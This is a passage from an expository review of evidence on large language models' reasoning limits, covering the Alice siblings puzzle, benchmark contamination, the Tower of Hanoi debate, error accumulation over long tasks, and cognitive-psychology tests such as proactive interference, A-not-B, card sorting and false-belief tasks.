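These results call for caution because using a language model to remove ambiguous clauses may also remove the clauses most likely to mislead such models, which a test should keep. A second model acting as judge approved 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for the first, and the two often disagreed, although the drop was not significant with either selection. A set of 117 questions is also too small to rule out a loss of a few points. Human judges and a larger set would give a more reliable answer. For now, the best estimate for strong models on school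 problems with clearly irrelevant details is a drop of two points or less, compared with 32 points for GPT-4o in the original study.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

The review's puzzle about Alice and her siblings requires only adding one. If Alice has M sisters, her brother has M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. The number of brothers is irrelevant.

Nezhurina and colleagues asked this question with four different pairs of numbers. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had 4 brothers and 1 sister, and almost always wrong when she had 4 sisters and 1 brother. It tried each version 60 times, so chance can't explain the difference. Averaged over the four versions, GPT-4o got 59% right, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most of the other conventional models scored below 40%, and some never gave a correct answer.

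The researchers ruled out several simple explanations by changing only the final question. Models that had failed to count the brother's sisters could reliably say how many girls there are in total, which also requires adding one to the number of sisters. They could also say how many siblings Alice has and how many brothers her sister has. So they could read the numbers, add them up and work out that Alice is a girl, but they could not reliably take the brother's point of view and count Alice among his sisters.

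The four versions differ in word order as well as in their numbers. Two mention the brothers first and two mention the sisters first. GPT-4's best and worst versions differ in this order, so its swing from nearly 100% to nearly zero may partly reflect sensitivity to wording rather than to numbers. That would still be a weakness, since the order doesn't affect the answer.

A harder problem in the same study does not have this complication. Alice and Bob each belong to a circle of colleagues, and only Matilda belongs to both. Alice has M female colleagues and Bob has two, counting Matilda each time. Matilda's female colleagues are Alice, the other M − 1 women in Alice's circle and one woman in Bob's, which again makes M + 1. Only M changes between versions, but o1-preview was right less than 60% of the time on one version and more than 80% on another.

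For other reasoning models, Nezhurina and colleagues replaced the siblings with friends. In this version, Alice has some male and some female friends, who are all friends with each other and with nobody else, and the question is how many female friends one of the men has. The table compares the results with scores on two much harder problem sets: MATH-500, from secondary-school competitions, and the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

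| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Alice's friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 64.7% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 63.6% | 52.9% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 90.0% | 69.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 32B, trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning | 94.3% | 72.6% | 0.3% |

A person who could solve most of the problems in a national mathematics competition would rarely miss the question about Alice's friends. The model scored only 0.3%, so it must have made the same kind of mistake nearly every time. Reasoning models did much better overall than conventional ones. Across the friends problem and two harder ones, the largest conventional models averaged below 20%, while o3-mini and o1-preview averaged above 70% and their scores varied less between versions of each problem.

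These failures are better evidence for Marcus than those caused by changing the numbers in GSM-Symbolic, because they affected some of the strongest models of 2024 and the controls rule out arithmetic slips. But they come from a small family of puzzles, and Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that the variations lack diversity. They call the original puzzle easy for adults and arguably for children, but they base this on common sense, not on a test of people. The commercial models in the study date from January 2025 or earlier, so the study can't show whether the models of late 2026 still make these mistakes.

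### Tests that end up in the training data

A model could do well on competition problems and badly on Alice because it has seen the competition problems before. GSM8K, for example, has been public since 2021. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that most of the models they tested did better on the original questions than on the new ones, and they suggest this could be a sign of contamination. But the larger numbers in the new questions would also produce this pattern.

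Nezhurina and colleagues published their puzzle in May 2024 and later checked for contamination by writing a similar one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, solved nearly every version of the original, even with Bob in Alice's place. But it did badly on the new puzzle, which includes both of them as siblings. In one version, Alice has one sister, her brother Bob has four brothers, and the model must work out how many brothers Alice has. The answer is five because Bob is also her brother.

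They suspect that the original puzzle had leaked into Claude's training data. A month is little time for that to happen, and they had no access to the data, so this remains a guess. But they showed that a leak could have this effect. Llama 3.1 8B solved almost none of the original versions until they fine-tuned it on examples of the puzzle. It then solved most of them, including those with Bob in Alice's place, but still failed on the puzzle with both Alice and Bob.

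The fine-tuned model may have learned a shortcut such as "add one to the number of sisters". This gives the right answer to the original puzzle whatever the numbers are, but in the example with Alice and Bob it gives two instead of five.

A perturbation test can therefore miss contamination. Someone who tested the fine-tuned Llama only with new names and numbers would have concluded that it understood the problem. Once a template is public, developers can train on any number of versions of it, so a good score on a new version shows little. Testers also have to change the problem's structure without changing its difficulty. Training on similar problems doesn't always improve performance when the structure changes. When Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one added condition, it got slightly better at problems of that kind but worse at problems with two added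 conditions.

Tests of programming have the same weakness, because exercises and their solutions are easy to find online. Song and colleagues describe a model that failed after a change to the function name `remove_lowercase`, which suggests that it depended on familiar text. Success would be harder to interpret, because running the code on new inputs shows whether it works but not whether the model memorised it. A more informative test would change the task slightly, for example by asking for a function that removes every second lowercase letter, and check whether the model changes the code to match.

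## The Tower of Hanoi experiment and its critics

Testers can also vary a problem without changing its logic by using a puzzle that comes in many sizes. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models four such puzzles and found that accuracy fell to about zero once the puzzles were large enough. Critics attacked the paper's methods within days. A revised version in November dropped some of the disputed tests and defended the rest.

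### Four puzzles that grow

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, then moves the largest disc, then puts the smaller ones back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, and since one disc takes one move,

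M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

Three discs take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The solution gets much longer, but it repeats the same short procedure throughout.

In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line by sliding or jumping into a single empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player restacks blocks in a given order.

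Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek V3. They also tested o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked the moves, and any illegal move made the attempt a failure.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored about zero on the largest. With its reasoning mode on, Claude solved nearly all the five-disc puzzles. Marcus noted in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that it solved fewer than 80% of those with seven discs and almost none with eight.

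The models' chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles got bigger, then unexpectedly became shorter near the point where accuracy collapsed, although most were far below the token limit. The effect was strongest in o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that these models can gain only a limited amount from extra computation.

The researchers also put the recursive procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. The models still failed at about the same number of discs. Finding a solution should take more work than carrying one out, so they concluded that the models have trouble following logical steps.

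### Small errors over a thousand moves

Small errors accumulate especially fast in Hanoi, because each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves a puzzle with n discs with probability p^(2ⁿ − 1).

| Discs | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
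| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% | 66% |

Even a steady solver that slips once in a thousand moves would seem to collapse somewhere between eight and twelve discs.

But independent errors don't explain everything in Apple's data. An eight-disc puzzle is about as long as two seven-disc puzzles, so a model that solves 75% of the smaller ones should solve about 0.75², or 56%, of the larger ones, but Claude solved almost none. Claude also sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. If its error rate were constant, the number of discs would not affect its accuracy over the first 50 moves.

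### Lawsen's objections and Apple's revision

The leading rebuttal was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its first objection is that long solutions don't fit within the token limit. At ten tokens per move, twelve discs need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000, which is too many.

This doesn't explain why models failed at eight discs. An earlier version of the rebuttal put the limit at six or seven discs by assuming that a model rewrites its whole list after every move, but Lawsen corrected this after readers objected. The corrected version suggests that models choose to stop early, and quotes one that wrote "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

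Apple's data are fairly good evidence against this objection. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. A model that merely stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list of moves. The revised paper also leaves out Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve discs, where the token limit could matter.

Lawsen was right that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The original study had counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure. The revised version stops at five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues say their conclusion stands because most models already failed at three pairs, which takes only eleven crossings.

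However, another model did much better on the solvable puzzles. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a two-seat boat, the size Apple's team had used for three pairs. It struggled with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, then reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. That last puzzle has an easy solution: two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and so on for 197 crossings, with nobody separated from their own agent. The success is therefore little evidence of Gemini's ability to search for a solution, but it shows that the model could write out a long, regular one without a mistake.

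Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves Hanoi with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise figure. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and compare the models to a student who wants software to do the integrals in a mathematics exam. Recalling a textbook program is poor evidence of reasoning, but it suggests that the models knew the procedure and that their trouble lay in applying it move by move.

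Other critics blamed the randomness in how a program picks each token. Apple's team tested this by rerunning DeepSeek R1 with the most likely token always chosen. R1 then failed completely at eight discs, whereas with random picking it had succeeded 18.2% of the time with eight discs and failed completely at nine. Random picking is therefore not the main cause. Accumulated errors could still be a cause, because the most likely token may be wrong.

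Some critics thought that supplying the Hanoi procedure hadn't helped because the models had already learned it. The team repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again saw no real improvement. But the procedure in that prompt is a backtracking search, which tries each possible move and goes back when it gets stuck. Unlike the Hanoi procedure, it doesn't determine every move in advance, and following it could take far more steps than the solution itself. Hanoi is therefore the fairer test of whether a model can follow instructions.

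### Marcus, Mirzadeh and Willison

Marcus thought the Apple paper strengthened both his long-standing argument about unfamiliar cases and Subbarao Kambhampati's doubts about chains of thought. He pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957, and that a bright and patient seven-year-old can do it with practice. If a billion-dollar system can't solve it, he wrote, the chances that models like Claude or o3 will reach AGI seem "truly remote".

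Marcus also acknowledged, as a weakness in the argument, that many people fail with eight discs too. He answered that we invented computers to do long, tedious calculations reliably, and that AGI should combine this reliability with human adaptability. Reliability is a sensible standard for a machine that people will depend on, but failing to meet it doesn't necessarily show a lack of understanding, since someone who loses their place at move 150 may still understand the puzzle perfectly well.

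Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, told Marcus that the argument doesn't depend on a comparison with people. He said that the models' thoughts, and their failure to benefit from the supplied procedure, showed a process that was "not logical and intelligent". Apple's study has no human scores. A fair comparison would also need care, because a person at a real tower can see where every disc is, while the model has to work this out from the moves it has written. But the model could write out the position after each move, and with eight discs it had enough tokens to do so.

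In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, a post about Marcus's essay of the same name, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) objected to the whole debate. He cared only whether LLMs have useful applications today, not whether they will lead to AGI. He already found reasoning models useful, particularly with tools, regardless of how they performed on the Tower of Hanoi. Marcus replied that he could still challenge claims that AGI is imminent even if LLMs have some uses.

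Both positions can be right, since they concern different things. But one of Marcus's points should also matter to Willison's readers. A user who sees a model handle four discs perfectly may conclude that it has a general solution, and find out otherwise only when the task gets longer.

### Knowing a procedure and carrying it out

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the models in Apple's study failed at execution (carrying out a plan) rather than planning. To measure execution alone, they gave models a list of common words, each with a number, and then named words one after another. The model had to look up each word's number and add it to a running total, so it didn't need to plan or use outside knowledge.

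Qwen3-32B, an open model, was almost perfect on the first step when it answered directly, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual steps also fell as it went on, which the simple formula for independent errors doesn't account for.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. Ordinary models, including the largest, made more new errors as the number of errors in the record increased. This could be because next-token prediction favours continuing a transcript full of mistakes with another mistake. Reasoning versions of Qwen3 were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong.

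The researchers then measured how many additions a model could do in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek V3 could do no more than six when it answered directly. When models wrote out their reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

Small gains in accuracy have a large effect here. If p is constant, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of no mistakes is

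H = ln 0.5 / ln p,

which gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. A test of single steps would hardly register the difference between the last two. However, additions are easier than Hanoi moves, because a model can add numbers in any order, whereas the right move depends on where all the previous moves have left the discs. GPT-5's score doesn't mean that it could make 2,176 correct moves.

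Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, removed most of the planning from the Tower of Hanoi. They numbered the discs in random order, so that a memorised solution wouldn't help, and told the models to choose each disc by writing the move number in binary and finding the last 1. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary. The last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1 and two Gemini models still collapsed as the number of moves increased.

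Raju and Netrapalli explain this by small errors in attention. At each step the network should attend to only a few tokens, but it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. These errors add up over a long text, and the model outputs a wrong token when their total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable parameters: r, the level of noise, and q, roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

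accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 steps, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. Independent errors that also gave 63% at 100 steps would give 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. The new formula therefore predicts a longer run of success and then a steeper fall, which is closer to what happened to Claude between seven and eight discs.

The formula fitted most of the results from eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt prescribed one method, the formula worked again. A curve with two adjustable parameters can fit many kinds of decline, so this supports the explanation without proving that attention is the cause. (Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models.)

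The word "execution" also covers more than one kind of mistake. An error analysis in *LEAD* (2026) separates errors in choosing a move from errors in working out the resulting position. In Checker Jumping, most of the errors by OpenAI's o4-mini were in the new position, often because it miscopied a long row of same-coloured checkers. In Hanoi, most of its errors were in choosing the move. Those could be slips in applying a rule the model has learned, or signs that it hasn't learned the rule, and counting errors can't distinguish between the two.

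Models may also fail to notice a mistake. In a seven-disc example from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves and then put disc 5 on top of disc 3. It made another 40 moves and declared the puzzle solved at move 63, although the shortest solution takes 127.

### A million moves without an error

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether long outputs caused the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each new prompt from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They began to struggle at four discs and often made legal moves back and forth without making progress. The researchers concluded that output limits can't be the whole explanation. But dividing the task this way doesn't correct any mistakes, and the model still had to get all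 255 moves right to solve the eight-disc puzzle.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues added a way to correct errors. Their system solved Hanoi with 20 discs, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, and made separate calls for every move. Each call received a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system collected answers until one was three votes ahead. It discarded any answer in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because about one in ten of the very long answers was wrong, compared with roughly one in a thousand of the shorter ones.

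If each call is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, the chance that a wrong answer gets k votes ahead first is about

((1 − p) / p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the chance of an error on each move is one in a billion, so the system has about a 99.9% chance of making a million moves without an error. A single call per move at the same accuracy would have practically no chance. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which wasn't true of every move, since one took 18 rounds of voting.

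Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per move hardly changed as they added discs, whereas in Apple's test Claude sometimes made its first mistake sooner on a bigger puzzle. The difference suggests that much of the difficulty comes from handling the whole solution in one long text rather than from any single move.

The result is evidence that LLMs can take part in long, exact procedures. It is weaker evidence that they can reason through one on their own, because people supplied the strategy and decided how to divide the task, and ordinary software counted the votes and passed each position to the next call. Marcus could fairly call this the kind of hybrid he recommends, though the model still chose every move.

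Newer models do better on their own but still have limits. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also in Apple's study, generally failed at lower levels. Progress was uneven, though. On Hanoi, GPT-5 Pro failed at the fourth level, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed.

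Utsho and colleagues argue that a model with a real algorithm should get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse points to pattern matching. But their paper gives the formula for independent errors and notes that it leads to a sharp collapse in Hanoi. They also count any answer that is incomplete or unreadable when the token budget runs out as a "collapse", which leaves them open to Lawsen's objection again. Their results are a useful record of what 2025 models could do, but they don't show why the models failed.

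### Do the written steps show how a model gets its answer?

Mirzadeh and Lawsen disagree about what the models were doing, but both rely on what the models wrote. Mirzadeh cites the models' thoughts as evidence of an illogical process, while Lawsen cites the sentence about not making the answer too long as evidence of a decision. Both inferences hold only if the text reflects the computation that produced the answer.

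However, Quanta Magazine describes experiments with dots and irrelevant chains that suggest the content of the chain matters little on some tasks. It should matter more when each step depends on the one before. In Hanoi, a model that has written down the current position can use it for the next move, whereas with dots it would have to work out the position again.

Apple's team extracted every complete solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote while thinking. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On harder puzzles, it tried wrong solutions first and found a correct one later. With eight or more discs, almost none of the solutions in its thoughts were correct.

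On the easy puzzles, Claude could still give the right answer after writing wrong solutions, so its answer didn't simply continue from the last solution it had considered. On the hardest ones, the wrong answers matched the wrong solutions in the chain. These observations cover only the content and order of the text, so they don't show which parts of it affected the answer.

Finding that out requires changing the text and checking whether the answer changes too. Sinha and colleagues did this with answers from earlier turns, and the ordinary models clearly depended on them. Qwen3's reasoning versions didn't, and their thoughts never referred to those answers, so here the chain was at least consistent with the behaviour. But the researchers changed only the earlier answers, and the software had already removed the reasoning behind them, so the test doesn't show whether each new answer followed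 from the reasoning written just before it.

Other evidence shows that the quality of a model's explanation does not always match the quality of its answer. Marcus cites work by Kambhampati in which the reasoning looked correct but the final answer was sometimes wrong. Utsho and colleagues saw models state the rules of a puzzle correctly and then break them. On the chameleon puzzle, by contrast, o1 gave the right answer for a bad reason.

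A simulator can check every move in the Tower of Hanoi, so judging whether a model failed or succeeded doesn't depend on how anyone reads its chain of thought. Nobody had to trust GPT-4.1 mini's explanations to confirm that it had moved all 20 discs correctly. But no simulator can check a model's explanation of why it ranked one job applicant above another, and an employer who relies on that explanation may never learn what actually decided the ranking.

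## Memory, rule-switching and false-belief tests from psychology

People can't always explain their own choices accurately, so psychologists often ignore the explanations and set simple tasks in which a particular mistake points to a particular weakness. Song and colleagues review many studies that gave such tasks to LLMs. The review reports weaknesses in four abilities: working memory (holding information in mind while using it), inhibition (holding back a habitual response), cognitive flexibility (switching to a new rule) and theory of mind (working out what other people believe, want or feel). It classes the weaknesses in the first three as fundamental failures.

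### Reporting the latest value

In a classic memory experiment, people learn one word to go with a cue, then a different word for the same cue, and have to recall the newer one. The older word makes this harder, an effect psychologists call proactive interference. People who resist it well tend to have better working memories.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, turned this into a test for LLMs. The prompt contains a long list such as "visual art: Braque; tools: hook remover; visual art: Pollock", and the model has to give the last value in each category. The main experiment used 46 categories, each with 3 to 400 values, in shuffled order. A short program can do this perfectly by storing one value per category and overwriting it whenever a new one appears. The test is therefore directly relevant to Marcus's theory that standard neural networks lack an operation for binding values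 to variables.

Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. Going from 3 updates to 400 takes about seven doublings, so a model that fell from 100% to zero over that range would lose about 14 points per doubling and reach 50% at about 35 updates. Of the models tested, the largest were still fairly accurate at 400 updates, while all but one of the medium-sized ones had dropped to zero. Maximum prompt length made no significant difference.

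Most of the wrong answers were earlier values from the right category. With few updates, models tended to give a value from just before the last one. With more updates, they gave values from further back, and under the heaviest loads they also gave values that weren't in the list.

Longer lists are harder in other ways too, so Wang and Sun also kept the list the same and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, was right nearly every time when reporting two categories but less than 5% of the time when reporting all 46. The list's length alone can't explain that drop, although giving 46 answers in one reply is also more work than giving two.

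Telling the models to forget the earlier values hardly helped. The gain was under 10 points at 100 updates, and the errors then clustered just before the instruction. The researchers had more success when they inserted a question about the current values and an invented reply, as if that part of the task were finished. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates as it normally did with 30 to 45.

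*Learning to Forget* (2026) blames the attention mechanism, in which every earlier entry takes part in every computation and nothing selectively suppresses the outdated ones. A simple calculation shows how this could produce the curve. Suppose the network gives the latest value 100 times as much weight as each older one. After n updates, the latest value's share of the attention is

100 / (100 + n − 1),

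which is 98% for 3 updates, 81% for 25, 50% for 100 and 20% for 400. Between 25 and 400, each doubling costs about 15 points. The network is as good as ever at telling new values from old ones, but the old ones gradually outweigh the new one by sheer number. A real model has many layers and can make much sharper distinctions than this, so the calculation shows only that the effect needs no special defect.

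Chains of thought didn't help in three of the four pairs of models that Wang and Sun compared. They could test the reasoning versions only up to about 100 updates, because beyond that the models used up their output on thinking. Their tests ended in May 2025. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reported that in all 39 models it covered, old values disrupted the recall of new values more than new values disrupted the recall of old ones, which is the reverse of the usual human pattern. More than 97% of the wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty. If a patient's blood pressure was 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge, a model that gives 128 as the latest reading will probably sound as sure as one that gives 125.

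Other tests of working memory suggest the opposite. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) asked six open models to repeat 50 digits. The models repeated them almost perfectly, while people manage about seven. The models also did far better than people at remembering numbers while checking sums. Reversing a list was harder for them. Llama 3.1 70B correctly reversed 15 digits 83% of the time, Qwen2-72B 51% and Qwen2-7B never, though people can typically reverse only five.

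Whether LLMs have limited working memory, as the review states, depends heavily on the test. Models retain information easily because the text stays in the prompt, but they have trouble when they must rearrange the information or identify which part is still current.

### A run of the same answer

At around eight to twelve months, babies make what psychologists call the A-not-B error. An experimenter hides a toy under box A several times and lets the baby find it, then hides it under box B while the baby watches. The baby reaches for box A again. Psychologists take this as a sign of weak inhibition.

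Pengrui Han, Peiyang Song and colleagues adapted the test for LLMs in *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning* (2024). (Han and Song later wrote the review with Goodman.) They gave models a series of solved two-option multiple-choice questions, followed by a new question. In the altered version, the answer to every solved question was A and the answer to the new one was B. The table shows the scores after 25 solved questions.

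| Model | Arithmetic, ordinary examples | Arithmetic, all examples "A" | Science, ordinary examples | Science, all examples "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 6% | 96% | 90% |
| Llama 3 70B | 28% | 24% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 86% | 92% | 96% | 94% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 50% | 28% | 92% | 94% |

The 83.3% drop mentioned in the paper's abstract is Llama 3 8B's fall from 36% to 6%, or 30 percentage points. Random guessing would score about 50% on questions with two options, but both Llama models scored well below that even with ordinary examples, so something besides habit was lowering their scores. The right answer in the altered version is always B, which favours any model with a general preference for B and might explain why Qwen1.5 7B improved.

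The results for Qwen1.5 72B are clearer evidence of a habit. As the number of examples rose from 3 to 25, its arithmetic score fell from 68% to 28% when the answer to every example was A, but only from 66% to 50% when the examples were ordinary.

The effect was largest in arithmetic, the hardest subject for most of the models, and almost absent in science, where they nearly always knew the answer. This suggests that the models fell back on the pattern when they were unsure. A student who couldn't solve a question and noticed that the last 25 answers had all been A might sensibly pick A too. The baby, however, saw where the toy went. Following the pattern is a failure of inhibition only on questions the model would otherwise have got right. However, Han and colleagues report that adults avoid these errors easily.

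The flanker task, another test of inhibition, uses a row of letters. A person has to respond to the middle letter and ignore the others, so BBCBB calls for the response to C. People get 93% to 96% of these right, even when answering as fast as they can. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their 2026 study, found that models were nearly perfect when all the letters called for the same response. When the outer letters called for a different one, the models scored about 40% to 60%, no better than chance with two possible responses.

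The researchers acknowledge that the models may have had trouble finding the middle of the row, rather than trouble ignoring its ends. This is more plausible because the models process text as tokens. The researchers also made the models answer immediately, to match the time pressure on people. In the 2026 version, two small reasoning models did better on this task.

The best-known test of inhibition is the Stroop task, in which people see a word such as "red" printed in blue and must name the colour of the ink. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic Stroop psychological test* describes a study of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the journal *PNAS Nexus*. Both models were out of date by the time it appeared, and the models in the A-not-B study are older still. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether the leading models of late 2026 can hold back a habitual answer.

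### Sorting cards by a hidden rule

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures flexibility. A person gets a card with, say, four red triangles and has to match it to one of four others by shape, colour or number. The tester doesn't say which of the three counts, only whether each match is right or wrong. After a run of correct answers, the rule changes without warning. Some patients with damage to the brain's frontal lobe keep following the old rule.

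Kennedy and Nowak (2024), in *Cognitive Flexibility of Large Language Models*, described the cards in words and ran the test eight times per model, with 25 cards each time. GPT-4 got 82% right, Llama 70B 32%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 28.5% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 25.1%. On each turn, three of the four cards match under one rule each and the fourth matches under none, so random guessing scores 25%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was at chance over the whole test.

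The researchers also calculated the minimum accuracy for a flexible player, meaning one who always tries the other rules after a mistake. The rule changes after six correct answers in a row, and such a player needs at most two wrong guesses to find the new one, so their accuracy is at least 6 / (6 + 2), or 75%. Only GPT-4 scored higher than that.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's score is not evidence that LLMs have trouble switching rules, although Song and colleagues cite this study for that claim. A model that guessed would hardly ever reach a change of rule, because its chance of getting six answers right in a row is 1 in 4,096. Kennedy and Nowak don't attribute GPT-3.5 Turbo's result to inflexibility either, because it got only 38% right when the rule was always shape and 33% when it was always colour.

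They do blame inflexibility in the case of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored between 98% and 100% on each rule separately. But Gemini made no mistakes on the shape and number tests, not even on the first card of a run, which would be very unlikely unless it knew the rule in advance. If it did, its low score on the full test could come from an inability to discover a rule through feedback, whether or not the rule had just changed.

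Models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning also did badly in a later test. The six open models in the 2025 study by de Langis and colleagues got 27% to 44% right, compared with 70% to 80% for people. The models followed the previous rule in 31% to 50% of their answers. The 2026 version added prompts that explained a good strategy, but the models still scored well below people, and the two small reasoning models did no better.

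Larger reasoning models can do the rule-switching test. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reported this, and Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) later tested ten more recent models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. A player had to make five correct guesses in a row under each rule, and the score for that rule was five divided by the total number of guesses. One wrong guess before finding the rule gave 5/6, or 0.83, and two gave 0.71. A rule the player never completed scored zero. The table shows the average scores on the harder version, which adds background colour as a fourth rule.

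| Player | Cards described in words | Cards shown as pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven people, with earlier moves on view | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.23 | 0.07 |

When the cards were described in words, five of these six models did about as well as people. That is hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs' architecture prevents them from switching rules. Some of the same models failed when the cards were shown as pictures, but in that format misreading a card can look the same as failing to follow the rule. Qwen3-VL-235B failed in both formats, so training a model to reason doesn't automatically give it the ability to switch rules.

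### The transparent bag of popcorn

Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. She thinks it contains chocolate, but to work that out, readers have to set aside what they know and consider what Sam knows. Children usually learn to do this between the ages of four and six.

Michal Kosinski of Stanford tested language models on 40 false-belief tasks. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports that GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged in these models as a by-product of learning to predict text.

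Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, argued against this by changing details of the story so that Sam should believe something different. GPT-3.5 had passed the original version. The table gives the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to "chocolate" as Sam's belief in each altered story.

| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
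| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her that it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag with popcorn and wrote the label herself | 87% |

Sam has no good reason to believe the label in any of these stories. The model seems to have learned that stories like this end with a mistaken belief, much as o1 reused a familiar argument on the chameleon puzzle.

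Kosinski replied that Ullman had used only two of the 40 tasks and one version of GPT-3. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covers the exchange and notes that GPT models dominate this research. Kosinski's objection is fair with regard to failure rates, which can't be estimated from a handful of stories. But the stories are enough to show that a model can pass the original version without keeping track of what Sam can see.

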